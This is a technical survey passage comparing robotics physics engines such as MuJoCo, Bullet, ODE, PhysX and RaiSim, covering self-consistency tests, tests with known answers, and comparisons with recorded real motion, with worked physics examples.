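*Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robots that push objects, summarises the 2015 results and notes that MuJoCo's developers wrote the study. The developers had disclosed this, offered their code on request, and thanked Erwin Coumans, Bullet's creator, for suggestions and criticism. They also reported results unfavourable to MuJoCo, including its last place for speed in the capsule test and the Cartesian engines' better performance on linear momentum.

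The more likely problem is unequal expertise. MuJoCo's developers had spent five years building it and knew which of its settings mattered, but they had to work from manuals and forums for the other engines. The appendix describes the difficulties they had. They couldn't get stable runs from ODE's exact solver, although another group had. Havok had no flat ground, so they used a large box. Bullet's new joint-coordinate mode worked poorly in contact, so they used it only in tests without contact. They also built a version for PhysX's "articulations", but found that these were not true joint coordinates at the time, had difficulty limiting the joints to a single axis, and left the results out. They did not try Havok's joint-coordinate option.

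As a result, every contact test compares one engine in joint coordinates with others in Cartesian coordinates. The study is good evidence that joint coordinates suit robots, but weaker evidence about MuJoCo's contact model, since no test with contact varies the model while holding the coordinates fixed. ETH Zurich's later *SimBenchmark* avoided this problem by running Bullet's robots in joint coordinates, but its researchers, like those in the 2015 study, were testing their own engine. Outsiders also could not check MuJoCo's source code in 2015. DeepMind bought the engine in 2021 and finished publishing the source in May 2022 (Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool, 2022, *Open-sourcing MuJoCo*).

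### A consistent engine can be wrong

A more basic objection, which does not depend on who ran the tests, is that a self-consistent engine can still converge to the wrong motion. Erez and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish integration errors from model errors and leave model errors outside the paper's scope, but they still call the consistency results the most informative ones about overall accuracy.

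Consider a free body whose moments of inertia about its three axes are 1, 2 and 3 kg·m². With no torque on it, Euler's equation from the previous section becomes

$$\dot\omega_1 = -\omega_2\omega_3, \qquad \dot\omega_2 = \omega_1\omega_3, \qquad \dot\omega_3 = -\tfrac{1}{3}\,\omega_1\omega_2$$

The body starts with a spin of 10 radians per second about the middle axis and a slight error of 0.1 about the first axis, so $\omega = (0.1,\ 10,\ 0)$. While the error is small, it grows by a factor of about 320 per second. The spin about the middle axis falls to zero after about one second, and the body has turned over after 2.1 seconds. It then turns over again every 2.1 seconds.

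Now leave out the gyroscopic term. All three right-hand sides become zero, so $\omega$ never changes and the body never flips.

The tests barely detect the mistake. An engine that integrates steady rotation about a fixed axis exactly, which is easy to do, will have zero self-consistency error at every step size. Its energy stays at 100.005 joules, which is correct. The mistake shows up only in the angular momentum, and in this example the vector, about 20 units long, wobbles by at most 0.2, or one per cent. The violation is obvious if the body instead starts out spinning at 10 radians per second about both the first and third axes. The direction of its angular momentum then swings through 53 degrees and back on every turn, although nothing is pushing on it.

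An engine can include the term but integrate it poorly. From that second start, one explicit Euler step of 10 ms takes $\omega$ from $(10,\ 0,\ 10)$ to $(10,\ 1,\ 10)$, and the energy rises from 200 to 201 joules. Although this engine has the right equations, it would score worse on consistency and energy than the engine that omits the term.

The example is realistic. Erez and colleagues report that PhysX and Havok both ignored this term, which they call "Coriolis forces", and judged both engines unsuitable where accuracy matters. On NVIDIA's developer forum, nuun reported in *What exactly is returned by PxRigidBody::getAngularVelocity() ?* that a PhysX body given three different moments of inertia and a random spin kept a constant angular velocity. The first reply said that this was correct because no forces were acting. nuun rightly pointed out that constant angular momentum does not mean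 constant angular velocity.

The omitted term does not explain why PhysX and Havok were the least consistent engines in the 2015 comparison. Leaving out a term usually makes a body easier to integrate, and in the flat chain this term is zero because every link turns about the same fixed direction.

The objection applies more to MuJoCo, whose self-consistent limit includes soft contact. Howell and colleagues dropped a simulated Atlas onto a floor and found that in MuJoCo its feet sank 28 mm at a 10 ms step and 46 mm at a 1 ms step. A shorter step did not remove the overlap, because MuJoCo's contact law permits it. *Contact Models in Robotics* says that the compliance in MuJoCo "has no physical purpose" and calls it a numerical trick. That is too strong as a general statement, since rubber feet are soft. But soft contact does improve results on a consistency test, whether or not the real contact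 was soft, because it spreads an impact over several steps, and spread-out forces are easier to reproduce at a different step size.

### Which findings have aged

The verdict on PhysX is now the most outdated, because the engine has since added both the gyroscopic term and true joint coordinates. According to a Unity forum thread, *Calculating the angular velocity change of a Rigidbody given torque and timestep*, the handling of rotation changed between versions 4 and 5. The gyroscopic term is still optional, though, so the version number alone doesn't show whether a given simulation uses it.

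Some recent papers still repeat the outdated claim about PhysX. *Unreal Robotics Lab* (Embley-Riches, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that PhysX "omits Coriolis forces", and its simulator uses MuJoCo as the only physics engine, partly because of MuJoCo's accuracy. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) describes an underwater robot in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's simulator, which runs on PhysX. The robot's controller leaves the rigid-body Coriolis term to PhysX and adds only the part due to the surrounding water. Adding the whole term, as the 2015 description would suggest, would count the rigid-body part twice and give the vehicle a torque that has no physical cause.

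Bullet has also changed. In the forum thread *Modelling a gyroscope in Bullet*, one user said the implicit gyroscopic term was new in the 2.84 builds, and another warned that the explicit option is accurate only with a very small time step. The 1/32 ms grasping step also dates from before people routinely used Bullet's joint-coordinate mode for robots.

MuJoCo's general lead in accuracy is also less certain than Embley-Riches and colleagues suggest when they call it "unmatched". *GAUGE* (2026) compared simulations with recorded real motion and found that Isaac Sim had the lowest errors on several rigid-body tests. This doesn't contradict the result on self-consistency, which is a different kind of accuracy.

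The finding about time steps has held up best. *CENIC* (2025) still treats the choice of step as a central limitation of Bullet, MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and similar tools, because a suitable value depends on the size of the objects, the stiffness of the contacts and the frequency of the controller. It proposes that the engine adjust the step as it runs to keep the error within a limit set by the user. The 2015 grasping results show why this would be useful. One engine worked well with a step eight times longer than another could handle, and the only sign that a step was too long was that the capsule was dropped.

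Havok's results are the hardest to update because the 2015 figures for its Cartesian mode are still the main published evidence on how it simulates a robot.

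## Tests with known correct answers

Self-consistency tests can fail to detect a missing gyroscopic term. To catch that kind of mistake, researchers need scenes whose outcome they can work out without an engine. The motion of a box sliding under a steady push can be solved exactly, and even where no exact solution exists, as with a falling robot, total energy must stay constant.

*SimBenchmark*, by Dongho Kang and Jemin Hwangbo of ETH Zurich, is the main collection of tests with known correct answers for robotics engines. They tested Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo, the open-source engine DART (Dynamic Animation and Robotics Toolkit) and their own engine, RaiSim. *SimBenchmark* doesn't include PhysX or Havok, but older studies cover both.

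Kang and Hwangbo ran every test on one laptop processor and used only simple shapes such as balls and boxes. According to SimBenchmark's *Methodology*, they set damping, ERP and CFM to zero. They turned on the gyroscopic term in ODE, left it on in Bullet, and mostly kept MuJoCo's default solver settings. They judged each engine by its full speed-accuracy curve, so the rankings below reflect both speed and accuracy.

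| Test | Correct outcome | Engines, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling | A pushed box slides at a known speed | Bullet, RaiSim, MuJoCo (ODE and DART failed) |
| Bouncing | Energy stays constant | RaiSim, ODE, Bullet, DART (MuJoCo left out) |
| Ball pile | No overlap | RaiSim, ODE, then Bullet, MuJoCo and DART level |
| Elastic ball pile | Energy stays constant | RaiSim, ODE, Bullet, DART (MuJoCo left out) |
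| ANYmal momentum | Linear momentum stays constant | ODE, MuJoCo with RK4, RaiSim, then Bullet and MuJoCo with Euler level, DART |
| ANYmal energy | Energy stays constant | MuJoCo with RK4, RaiSim, then Bullet and MuJoCo with Euler level, ODE, DART |
| ANYmal speed | The robots keep standing | RaiSim, MuJoCo, Bullet, DART, ODE |

RaiSim comes first in four tests out of seven.

### The diagonal push

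In SimBenchmark's *Rolling test*, a 10 kg box carries 25 balls of 1 kg each, and a 150 N force pushes the box across the floor. The friction coefficient is 0.4 between the box and the floor and 0.8 between the balls and the box. The time step is 1 ms.

The load presses on the floor with $35 \times 9.81 = 343$ N, so friction can resist a push of up to $0.4 \times 343 = 137$ N. The other 13 N has to accelerate the box. The balls roll as the box moves under them, and a solid ball on an accelerating surface picks up two sevenths of the surface's acceleration. The 25 kg of balls therefore hold the box back only as much as 7.1 kg of fixed cargo would:

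$$a = \frac{150 - 137.3}{10 + 7.1} \approx 0.74 \text{ m/s}^2$$

After one second the box should be moving at 0.74 m/s and the balls at 0.21 m/s.

Kang and Hwangbo pushed the box with 150 N, aimed halfway between the x and y axes, so the component along each axis was $150/\sqrt{2} = 106$ N. An engine with a friction pyramid compares each component separately with the 137 N limit. Both are smaller, so friction cancels them and the box stays where it is. Moving it in that direction would take 194 N in such an engine. Because 150 N lies between 137 and 194 N, whether the box moves shows whether the engine uses a friction pyramid. In ODE and DART, the box did not move under the diagonal push, but it did when the same push pointed along the y axis.

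By the same arithmetic, the box stays stuck with a pyramid whenever the push is between about 24 and 66 degrees from an axis. At 10 degrees from the x axis, the components are 148 N and 26 N. Only the first exceeds the limit, so the box slides exactly along the x axis instead of in the direction of the push. A robot learning to push objects in such an engine would learn from objects that slide more easily along the axes than diagonally.

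Bullet's solver was the most accurate in this test. RaiSim's error stopped shrinking at a value that Kang and Hwangbo consider negligible, and RaiSim ran much faster. In MuJoCo the box jittered as it slid, and the jitter grew with the time step. They attribute the jitter to MuJoCo's soft contact model.

ODE did much better in an older friction test. Boeing (2009), in *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer*, placed a box on a plane and tilted the plane until the box began to slide, which should happen when the tangent of the angle equals the friction coefficient. ODE came second of the six engines. The results are compatible if Boeing's slope pulled the box along one of the pyramid's axes, because the pyramid and cone have the same limit there and the test couldn't tell them apart.

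RaiSim's small error doesn't show that its contact law is right in general. According to *Contact Models in Robotics*, MuJoCo's relaxed law lets the normal force do positive work on a sliding body. RaiSim prevents this with an extra restriction on the contact force, but its friction then violates Coulomb's law, which requires friction to act in the direction that removes energy fastest. This flaw probably has little effect when a box is pushed in a straight line.

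### Bounces and overlaps

A ball with a coefficient of restitution $e$ leaves the floor at $e$ times its impact speed, so it rises to $e^2$ times the height it fell from. In SimBenchmark's *Bouncing test*, Kang and Hwangbo used elastic collisions ($e = 1$), which conserve energy. In the engines, the energy gradually increased because of errors in the contact impulses.

The best numbers for Havok and PhysX come from Hummel, Wolff and colleagues' *An Evaluation of Open Source Physics Engines* (2012). They compared Bullet, Havok, ODE, PhysX and Newton Game Dynamics, with as little tuning as possible, to find an engine for training astronauts to repair satellites. They dropped a simulated tennis ball with $e = 0.636$ from 2.54 m. The table gives the height of each bounce in centimetres.

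| Bounce | Correct | ODE 0.12 | Havok 7.1 | PhysX 9.12 | Bullet 2.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.7 | 101.8 | 100.7 | 106.7 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 41.6 | 38.4 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 21.0 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Hummel and colleagues write that every engine except Bullet stayed within 1 cm of the correct height, but in their figures PhysX's second bounce is almost 8 cm too high. In both games engines, the ball rises about twice as high as it should by the fourth bounce, then stops abruptly because the engines put it to sleep. Bullet's ball bounces as if $e$ were about 0.5, although the researchers say they set the coefficients correctly.

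SimBenchmark's *666 test* measures how far the balls in a pile sink into each other. In Bullet, the balls overlapped severely, but Kang and Hwangbo had switched off the engine's overlap correction, which is controlled by the error reduction parameter (ERP). They acknowledge that turning ERP on reduces the overlap.

Setting ERP, the overlap correction, to zero is a fair way to examine a contact solver, but a poor guide to how the engine behaves at its usual ERP of 0.2. ODE's exact solver failed with an ERP of zero, and in the rolling test the box sank into the ground. MuJoCo kept its equivalent of ERP because the virtual spring that pushes bodies apart is part of its contact law, so the tests removed overlap correction from some engines but not others.

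### A falling robot

In SimBenchmark's ANYmal momentum test, ODE conserved the robot's linear momentum best, followed by MuJoCo with RK4. ODE was the only engine in the test to use Cartesian coordinates, and Erez and colleagues had already found the same advantage for Cartesian engines. The two teams had different engines to promote, so their agreement makes this one of the most secure results in the field.

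For SimBenchmark's *ANYmal energy test*, Kang and Hwangbo lifted the robot into the air and dropped it, with contacts, motors, damping and joint limits disabled. MuJoCo with RK4 was by far the most accurate. RaiSim, which uses what they call a mid-point Euler scheme, was the most accurate of the engines that use Euler integration.

Part of this result has nothing to do with robots. Suppose a stone falls from rest for a time $t$ under semi-implicit Euler with step $h$. Its speed is correct, but it has fallen

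$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} g h t$$

and the second term shouldn't be there. With a 1 ms step, the stone is 4.9 mm too low after one second and has lost a thousandth of the energy it should have gained as speed. A method that averages the old and new velocities before moving the stone gets the fall exactly right, and so does RK4. If "mid-point" means this kind of averaging, the two best-placed methods got the falling part of the test free, and only the swinging legs could separate them.

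Boeing tested free fall by dropping a simulated sphere with 10 ms time steps. Semi-implicit Euler should put the sphere 4.9 cm too low after one second, and most engines had errors close to that. PhysX had the smallest error. Newton Game Dynamics had more than 40 times the expected error because it slows every moving object, a bit like air resistance.

A third test of free motion checks the gyroscopic term. In *Comparison of Rigid Body Dynamic Simulators for Robotic Simulation in Gazebo*, Peters and Hsu (2014) threw boxes with sides in the ratio 1:4:9, spinning about the side of length 4. Because this is the middle axis, the box should tumble while its angular momentum stays constant. They compared ODE, Bullet, DART and the biomechanics engine Simbody, all of which run inside Gazebo. In a second scene, with masses on springs, explicitly computed springs became unstable at large time steps.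 In a third, with a stack of boxes of very unequal inertias, simulating one second took 0.4 seconds of computing time in ODE, 0.5 in Bullet, 1.1 in DART and more than 100 in Simbody.

The two researchers also had the Atlas humanoid walk in the different engines. The walks looked similar, and the researchers concluded that it was "hard to say more without validation".

SimBenchmark's *ANYmal PD control test* mainly measures speed, with 1 to 225 copies of the robot standing on a flat floor under simple feedback control. In this test Kang and Hwangbo did use ERP, to keep each foot at one contact point. ODE was by far the slowest. ANYmal has a body and 12 hinged links, which ODE treats as 13 separate bodies, so it has to handle 78 numbers and 60 joint constraints per robot, compared with 18 numbers in joint coordinates. Treating the bodies separately is also what helps ODE conserve momentum well.

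In Bullet, the robots could not stay standing once there were more than 25 of them. Kang and Hwangbo attribute this to inaccurate contact impulses, but that can't be the whole explanation. Robots that don't touch each other should stand equally well however many there are, so something in the solver's settings or stopping rule must have depended on the size of the scene.

### When two tests of the same thing disagree

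Two studies, one by Boeing and one by Hummel and colleagues, simulated a chain of spheres hung between two supports and measured how far the joints stretched or sagged. Boeing found ODE the most accurate, though slow, and PhysX the second worst. In Hummel and colleagues' later study, PhysX's chain hardly moved, ODE's error grew rapidly with the length of the chain, and Bullet's spheres sagged by more than 30 cm.

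Any of three differences between the tests could explain the reversal. PhysX had gone through years of development under a new owner between the two tests. Boeing had used ODE's slower and more accurate solver. His chain could also swing, whereas Hummel and colleagues locked every joint and expected the chain to stay straight. Neither result shows how well today's PhysX holds a robot arm together.

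Boeing's tests, which had already appeared in a 2007 paper with Thomas Bräunl, show another way a score can be misleading. He poured 64 small spheres into a funnel made from a triangle mesh. In ODE and PhysX, spheres fell through the walls. In Bullet, the funnel held the spheres at 100 steps per second but not at 15. Boeing suspected that ODE and PhysX had mishandled the mesh his software passed to them, and thought they might pass if the funnel were built differently.

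He also balanced three spheres exactly on top of one another. They stayed balanced in every engine, which is an exact solution of the equations for a perfectly centred stack. He failed all of the engines anyway, because real spheres would roll off. Real objects are always slightly uneven, and the engines did not include that unevenness.

### Predictability

*Predictable behavior during contact simulation* (Chung and Pollard, 2016) compared Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE on how smoothly effects vary with causes, which is a separate property from correctness. A learning algorithm can improve by small adjustments if a slightly harder push moves a cube slightly further, but it learns little from each attempt if the harder push sends the cube somewhere unrelated.

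They first tuned each engine on a problem with a known answer, a 1 m cube tumbling down a slope. When the cube tips over an edge, it lands flat on the next face. If it neither slips nor bounces, conservation of angular momentum about the new edge gives its spin after the landing:

$$\omega_{\text{after}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\omega_{\text{before}}$$

The cube loses fifteen sixteenths of its rotational energy at every landing. On a slope of angle $\theta$, each roll adds $3g\sin\theta$ to $\omega^2$ (for a cube of this size), and the cube tips over the next edge only if

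$$\omega^2 > \frac{3g}{\sqrt{2}}\,\bigl(1 - \cos(45^\circ - \theta)\bigr)$$

Chung and Pollard started the cube at 2.4688 rad/s, which is just too slow to tip it on level ground, and tried slopes from 0 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps. Their equations give one roll at 1 to 25 degrees, two rolls at 26 and 27 degrees, and endless rolling at 28 degrees and above.

They then searched many combinations of friction, stiffness, damping and solver settings for each engine, always with a 1 ms time step. At first they kept the settings that best matched the number of rolls, but some of these made the cube wobble wildly on the way down. They therefore also judged the settings by how far the cube's axis of rotation strayed from horizontal.

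In the rolling-cube test, Bullet in joint coordinates came closest to the correct number of rolls, but its cube wobbled. MuJoCo with RK4 had the least wobble, but its cube incorrectly rolled over on level ground. MuJoCo with Euler had the best balance between roll count and wobble. In ODE, the cube rolled twice on the 21-degree slope instead of once. In ordinary Bullet, the cube lost most of its spin at the first landing on the 26-degree slope and rolled fewer times than on gentler slopes.

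The second experiment used the same settings, with the cube on a flat floor. In each trial, a force pushed the centre of the cube's top face for a tenth of a second, and the result was whichever face ended up on top. The trials covered many strengths and directions of push. A small change in the push should usually leave the same face on top, so the outcomes should form clean bands when plotted.

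The ranking was different this time. ODE had the most regular bands, and DART also did well. Ordinary Bullet had the least regular bands, and at one setting the cube came to rest balanced on an edge. Both versions of MuJoCo did poorly.

MuJoCo's result came largely from the tuning. The search had chosen a damping ratio of 0.5 instead of the default 1.0, which helped the cube keep enough energy on the slope but made it bounce on the flat. When Chung and Pollard restored the default in the RK4 version, the bands became much more regular, and the cube matched fewer of the correct rolls on the slope. So people can quote this paper as evidence that MuJoCo is the best engine or an unstable one, depending on which experiment they have in mind. (It also qualifies a complaint in *SimBenchmark* that users can't control how bouncy MuJoCo's contacts are. They can, through the damping, but not by entering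 a coefficient of restitution.)

ODE's success is also a little suspicious. The search left it with no error reduction and the softest available setting, and Chung and Pollard say its slope results were not close to the truth. An engine can be predictable because it smooths out the events that make real motion hard to predict. On the slope, the correct answer jumps from two rolls to endless rolling between 27 and 28 degrees, so an engine that smoothed out this jump would be wrong. Above about 50 N, the pushed cube leaves the ground, and the motion of a real cube thrown that hard would be very hard to predict.

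### Why the 2015 ranking looks different

Erez and colleagues found MuJoCo the most accurate engine by a wide margin, whereas Kang and Hwangbo's *SimBenchmark* ranks it first only on energy, and only with the RK4 integrator. The biggest reason for the difference is that the two teams measured error differently. In 2015, Erez and colleagues compared each engine with its own motion at a tiny time step, so MuJoCo's soft contact did not count as error. Kang and Hwangbo compared MuJoCo with perfectly rigid bodies, which made any softness an error. In tests without contact, where both teams measured the same conserved quantity, they both found that RK4 conserves energy best.

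SimBenchmark also ran Bullet's robots in joint coordinates, which removed one of the main advantages MuJoCo had in the 2015 contact tests. But an ERP of zero worsened Bullet's results in the ball pile test.

Each team was also testing its own engine, and each found that its engine did best. Developers tend to test what they have worked hard on. RaiSim's contact solver, for example, was new, and contact tests make up most of *SimBenchmark*. RaiSim was also unreleased at the time, so only people at the ETH Zurich laboratory could repeat the RaiSim tests.

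Boeing, Hummel and colleagues, and Chung and Pollard had no engine of their own in their comparisons, and none of them found an overall winner. In Boeing's study, almost every test had a different winner. I would trust that pattern more than any single ranking, even though the engine versions are old. Someone made a similar point about an even earlier comparison in the Bullet forum thread *Interesting, bit outdated Physics Engine comparison paper*. They wrote that its methods mattered more than its ranking, which was made for the specific purpose of adding a physics engine to the 3D authoring program Virtools.

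### Tests from 2026

Most newer tests are still run by people with a competing engine. Abderezaei, Nechyporenko and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation*, compared the GPU version of MuJoCo with exact solutions and with PBD-R, their own solver, which builds objects out of small spheres. They ran each scene for ten seconds with 1 ms steps.

In one scene, a 17 N force pushes a 4 kg box against friction of 15.7 N. Only 1.3 N is left to move the box, so a 1% error in friction causes a 12% error in distance. Across the seven scenes, MuJoCo's position errors were about as small as PBD-R's. MuJoCo did worse on rotation. In its simulation, the Stanford Bunny, a standard test shape with an irregular surface, began to tumble when it should have slid.

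When Abderezaei and colleagues varied the force and friction, the plain box also tumbled in MuJoCo under hard pushes. This is certainly an artifact if the friction coefficient is below 1, because the force acts through the centre of the box and so can't tip it, and friction can tip a cube only if the coefficient exceeds 1. Abderezaei and colleagues suspect that MuJoCo needed a shorter time step. They also had to allow its solver 50 iterations, far more than the two or three that its developers describe as usual, so the results may not apply to the standard version.

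*A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) reports another energy error in MuJoCo. In the test, a small sphere pushed a block with 24 times its mass. While the block stuck to the floor, MuJoCo's results matched those of the researchers' own simulator. When the sphere pushed hard enough to break that contact, the block in MuJoCo repeatedly sank into the ground and its kinetic energy rose sharply. The scene has no exact solution, but energy that comes from overlap is an error in any case.

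Conservation laws have a limit as a test, and Newton's cradle shows it well. Take three equal balls hanging in a row and touching, and let the first swing in at speed $v$. In a real cradle the last ball flies off at nearly $v$ and the others almost stop. An engine that solves both contacts at once, with perfectly elastic bounces, can get a different answer:

$$v_1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}v, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = \tfrac{2}{3}v$$

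The momentum is $-\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac23 = 1$ times the original and the energy is $\tfrac19 + \tfrac49 + \tfrac49 = 1$ times the original, so both are conserved exactly even though the motion is wrong. An engine that handles the collisions one after another gets the familiar result.

Current simulators still reproduce Newton's cradle poorly. *GAUGE* tested it in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, a recent simulator unrelated to Newton Game Dynamics. Genesis produced no valid run. In Isaac Sim and Newton, the balls that should have hung still never came to rest, and momentum passed along the row only 20% and 26% as efficiently, respectively, as in the real cradle.

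## Comparisons with recorded real motion

Researchers test an engine against real motion by recording a moving object and starting a simulation from the same state. They then measure how much the simulated motion differs from the recording.

The result depends partly on the engine's values for friction, stiffness and damping. Researchers can leave them at the defaults, measure them separately, or fit them by searching for the values that best reproduce the recording. This choice can change which engine matches the recording most closely.

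### A cube tossed onto a table

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared MuJoCo, Bullet and Drake, a robotics engine that models contacts as damped springs. The study used 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The cameras recorded 148 frames per second, and the engines took ten steps per frame. Shorter steps did not improve the predictions.

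For each engine, an automatic search chose three numbers: the friction coefficient, the contact stiffness and the contact damping. It looked for the values that gave the lowest average, over all the tosses, of

$$e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{2}{l}\,\lVert p_t-\hat p_t\rVert^2+\alpha_t^2\right)$$

Here $p_t$ and $\hat p_t$ are the recorded and simulated positions, $\alpha_t$ is the angle between the two orientations, and $l$ is the width of the cube.

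| | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error | Combined error $e$ | Fitted friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.38 | 0.22 |

All three engines reproduced most tosses well because this cube hardly bounces. Its coefficient of restitution is about 0.125, so in a flat landing it keeps less than 2% of its impact energy, and an engine only has to stop the cube to match the landing.

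Bounces are harder to simulate because the engine also has to get the cube's rebound speed right. In Drake and Bullet, the cube bounced too little. This usually made only a small difference, but in some tosses the real cube bounced and settled on a different face while the simulated one slid, which produced a rotation error of at least 90 degrees. A few such tosses explain why the rotation errors have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, larger than their average.

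The cube bounced more in MuJoCo, but its impacts were too soft. The fitted stiffness of 3,300 and damping of 45 (per kilogram) give a spring with a natural frequency of $\sqrt{3300} \approx 57$ radians per second and a damping ratio of $45/(2 \times 57) \approx 0.39$, well below MuJoCo's default of 1. Ignoring gravity, a cube landing flat on this spring at 1 m/s sinks about 1 cm, stays in contact for about 44 ms and leaves at 0.37 m/s, whereas at a restitution of 0.125 it should leave at 0.125 m/s. Acosta and colleagues could remove the extra bouncing from a single toss by tuning the parameters, but no setting improved MuJoCo's average over all the tosses.

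The researchers tuned only friction, stiffness and damping, to keep the engines comparable. Bullet also has a restitution setting, so its result doesn't show that Bullet can't simulate bouncing. Many of the badly predicted tosses involved a sliding impact on an edge or corner, but the researchers found no property that clearly separated them from the rest.

### A robot landing from a jump

The second dataset contains 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues started each simulation just before landing, applied the recorded motor torques, and compared the simulated and recorded motion during the 50 ms around the first impact. In such a short window, contact forces matter more than errors elsewhere in the robot model. The researchers left out Bullet because it had no built-in way to represent the extra inertia of Cassie's motors and gearboxes.

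MuJoCo had the lower error this time, at 30.0 against Drake's 38.0, measured as a weighted sum of squared errors with no physical unit. But the result doesn't show which contact model is better, because the two robot models also differed. The MuJoCo model contained the rods that connect Cassie's leg joints in closed loops, whereas the Drake model replaced them with stiff springs and added masses.

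Both engines closely matched the vertical speed of Cassie's pelvis throughout the impact. They did much worse when the robot landed on the backs of its feet, because the simulated robot twisted too sharply. Acosta and colleagues suspect that a real foot resists twisting because it touches the ground over an area, while the simulated feet touched it only at points.

The best MuJoCo settings for Cassie were a stiffness of 1,600 and a damping of 270, which give a damping ratio of about 3.4, almost nine times the ratio fitted to the cube. Cassie has rubber pads on its feet, so it is reasonable that its landings need different settings, but this difference means that nobody can fit MuJoCo's contact settings once and reuse them for every object.

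Acosta and colleagues conclude that many different contact settings work well and that extensive fitting is unnecessary. This is sound advice for landings like Cassie's, but the robot's feet did not slip, so the recordings contain almost no information about friction. The cube often slid, and the error in simulating it depended strongly on the friction coefficient.

### A robot arm at default settings

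In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) tested physics engines without tuning them. They recorded a six-jointed Kinova arm with 24 motion-capture cameras, accurate to within a millimetre. The arm turned one joint through 100 degrees, then moved two joints back and forth, then pushed a 7.5 cm plastic cube along a table.

They repeated the three tasks in MuJoCo, PyBullet and V-Rep (now called CoppeliaSim). V-Rep offered two versions of Bullet, as well as ODE, Newton Game Dynamics and the commercial engine Vortex. They kept most settings at their defaults. The table gives the distance error in metres, summed over many moments in each recording, so only the comparison between engines is meaningful.

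| | One joint | Two joints | Pushing the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet | 18.4 | 7.0 | 20.1 |
| V-Rep, Newton Game Dynamics | 18.8 | 5.6 | 21.1 |
| V-Rep, Vortex | 18.9 | 5.7 | 21.1 |
| MuJoCo | 24.2 | 49.4 | 23.5 |
| V-Rep, Bullet 2.83 | 26.7 | 80.0 | 25.2 |
| V-Rep, Bullet 2.78 | 27.4 | 81.2 | 25.0 |
| V-Rep, ODE | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |

PyBullet and V-Rep both ran Bullet, yet the error on the two-joint task was more than ten times as large in V-Rep. V-Rep used a time step of 50 ms and PyBullet one of 10 ms, and they also ran different versions of Bullet with different defaults. The table therefore compares complete set-ups more than physics engines.

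The last column is misleading for another reason. PyBullet has the lowest error there, but its gripper passed over the cube without touching it. The score tracked the arm's wrist, so it did not penalize missing the cube. No engine got both the cube's distance and rotation right. The real cube moved 9.8 cm and hardly rotated. The simulated cube moved 11.4 cm in MuJoCo and 8.7 cm in Bullet 2.83, but tipped over by 90 degrees in both.

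### The same arm after tuning

*Benchmarking Simulated Robotic Manipulation through a Real World Dataset* (2019), by Collins, McVicar and colleagues, followed with a larger set of recordings. The recordings cover ten tasks, two with the arm alone and eight in which the arm pushes a plastic or wooden object.

*Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (Collins, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used these recordings to tune PyBullet and four of V-Rep's engines, but not MuJoCo, PhysX or Havok. It used differential evolution, which starts with random groups of settings, combines them into new groups, and keeps any that reduce the error. The main experiment adjusted 31 settings, including friction, masses, motor limits and the time step. The error was the average distance between the real and simulated wrist, plus the distance between the object's real and simulated final positions.

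This table gives the lowest error on each task before and after tuning, in metres.

| Task | Best at default settings | Best after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arm alone | Newton, 0.144 | Newton, 0.097 |
| 2. Arm alone | Newton, 0.115 | Newton, 0.098 |
| 3. Cube | PyBullet, 0.176 | Bullet 2.78, 0.050 |
| 4. Cube | ODE, 0.167 | Bullet 2.83, 0.063 |
| 5. Cone | ODE, 0.291 | PyBullet, 0.051 |
| 6. Cone | ODE, 0.597 | PyBullet, 0.055 |
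| 7. Cylinder | PyBullet, 0.178 | Bullet 2.78, 0.055 |
| 8. Cylinder | PyBullet, 0.213 | PyBullet, 0.044 |
| 9. Cuboid | ODE, 0.117 | ODE, 0.052 |
| 10. Cuboid | ODE, 0.107 | ODE, 0.050 |

The best engine depends on the task. Newton Game Dynamics did best when the arm moved alone, versions of Bullet did best with objects that roll, and ODE did best with cuboids.

Tuning also changed the engines' ranking. At default settings, PyBullet had errors of 491 and 503 metres on the two cone tasks, which indicates that the simulation had become unstable. After tuning, it was the most accurate engine on both. ODE had been unstable on every task in the 2018 study, but in 2020 it ran all ten at default settings without trouble. Its earlier failure probably had more to do with the arm model than with ODE's general accuracy, since it seemed to start with parts of the simulated arm colliding with one another.

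Even after tuning, the remaining error may reflect the search for settings more than the engine. Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 57 adjustable settings, including the original 31. Adding settings cannot raise the lowest possible error, but the best error found on task 6 rose from 0.055 to 0.564 because the search was harder and ran out of time in some cases.

### What fitting does to a comparison

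Fitting can hide an engine's errors on one motion without correcting them. For example, suppose an engine has no proper friction and instead slows sliding objects in proportion to their speed. A real box and its simulated copy then stop after

$$d_{\text{real}} = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}, \qquad d_{\text{sim}} = \frac{v}{c}$$

where $v$ is the starting speed and $c$ is the strength of the drag. With $\mu = 0.18$ and a start at 1 m/s, the real box slides 28 cm, and $c = 3.5$ per second reproduces this perfectly. At 2 m/s the real box slides 113 cm but the simulated one only 57 cm. On the fitted motion the error is zero, and on the new one it is half the distance. To detect this, researchers need held-out data, meaning recordings that the search did not use.

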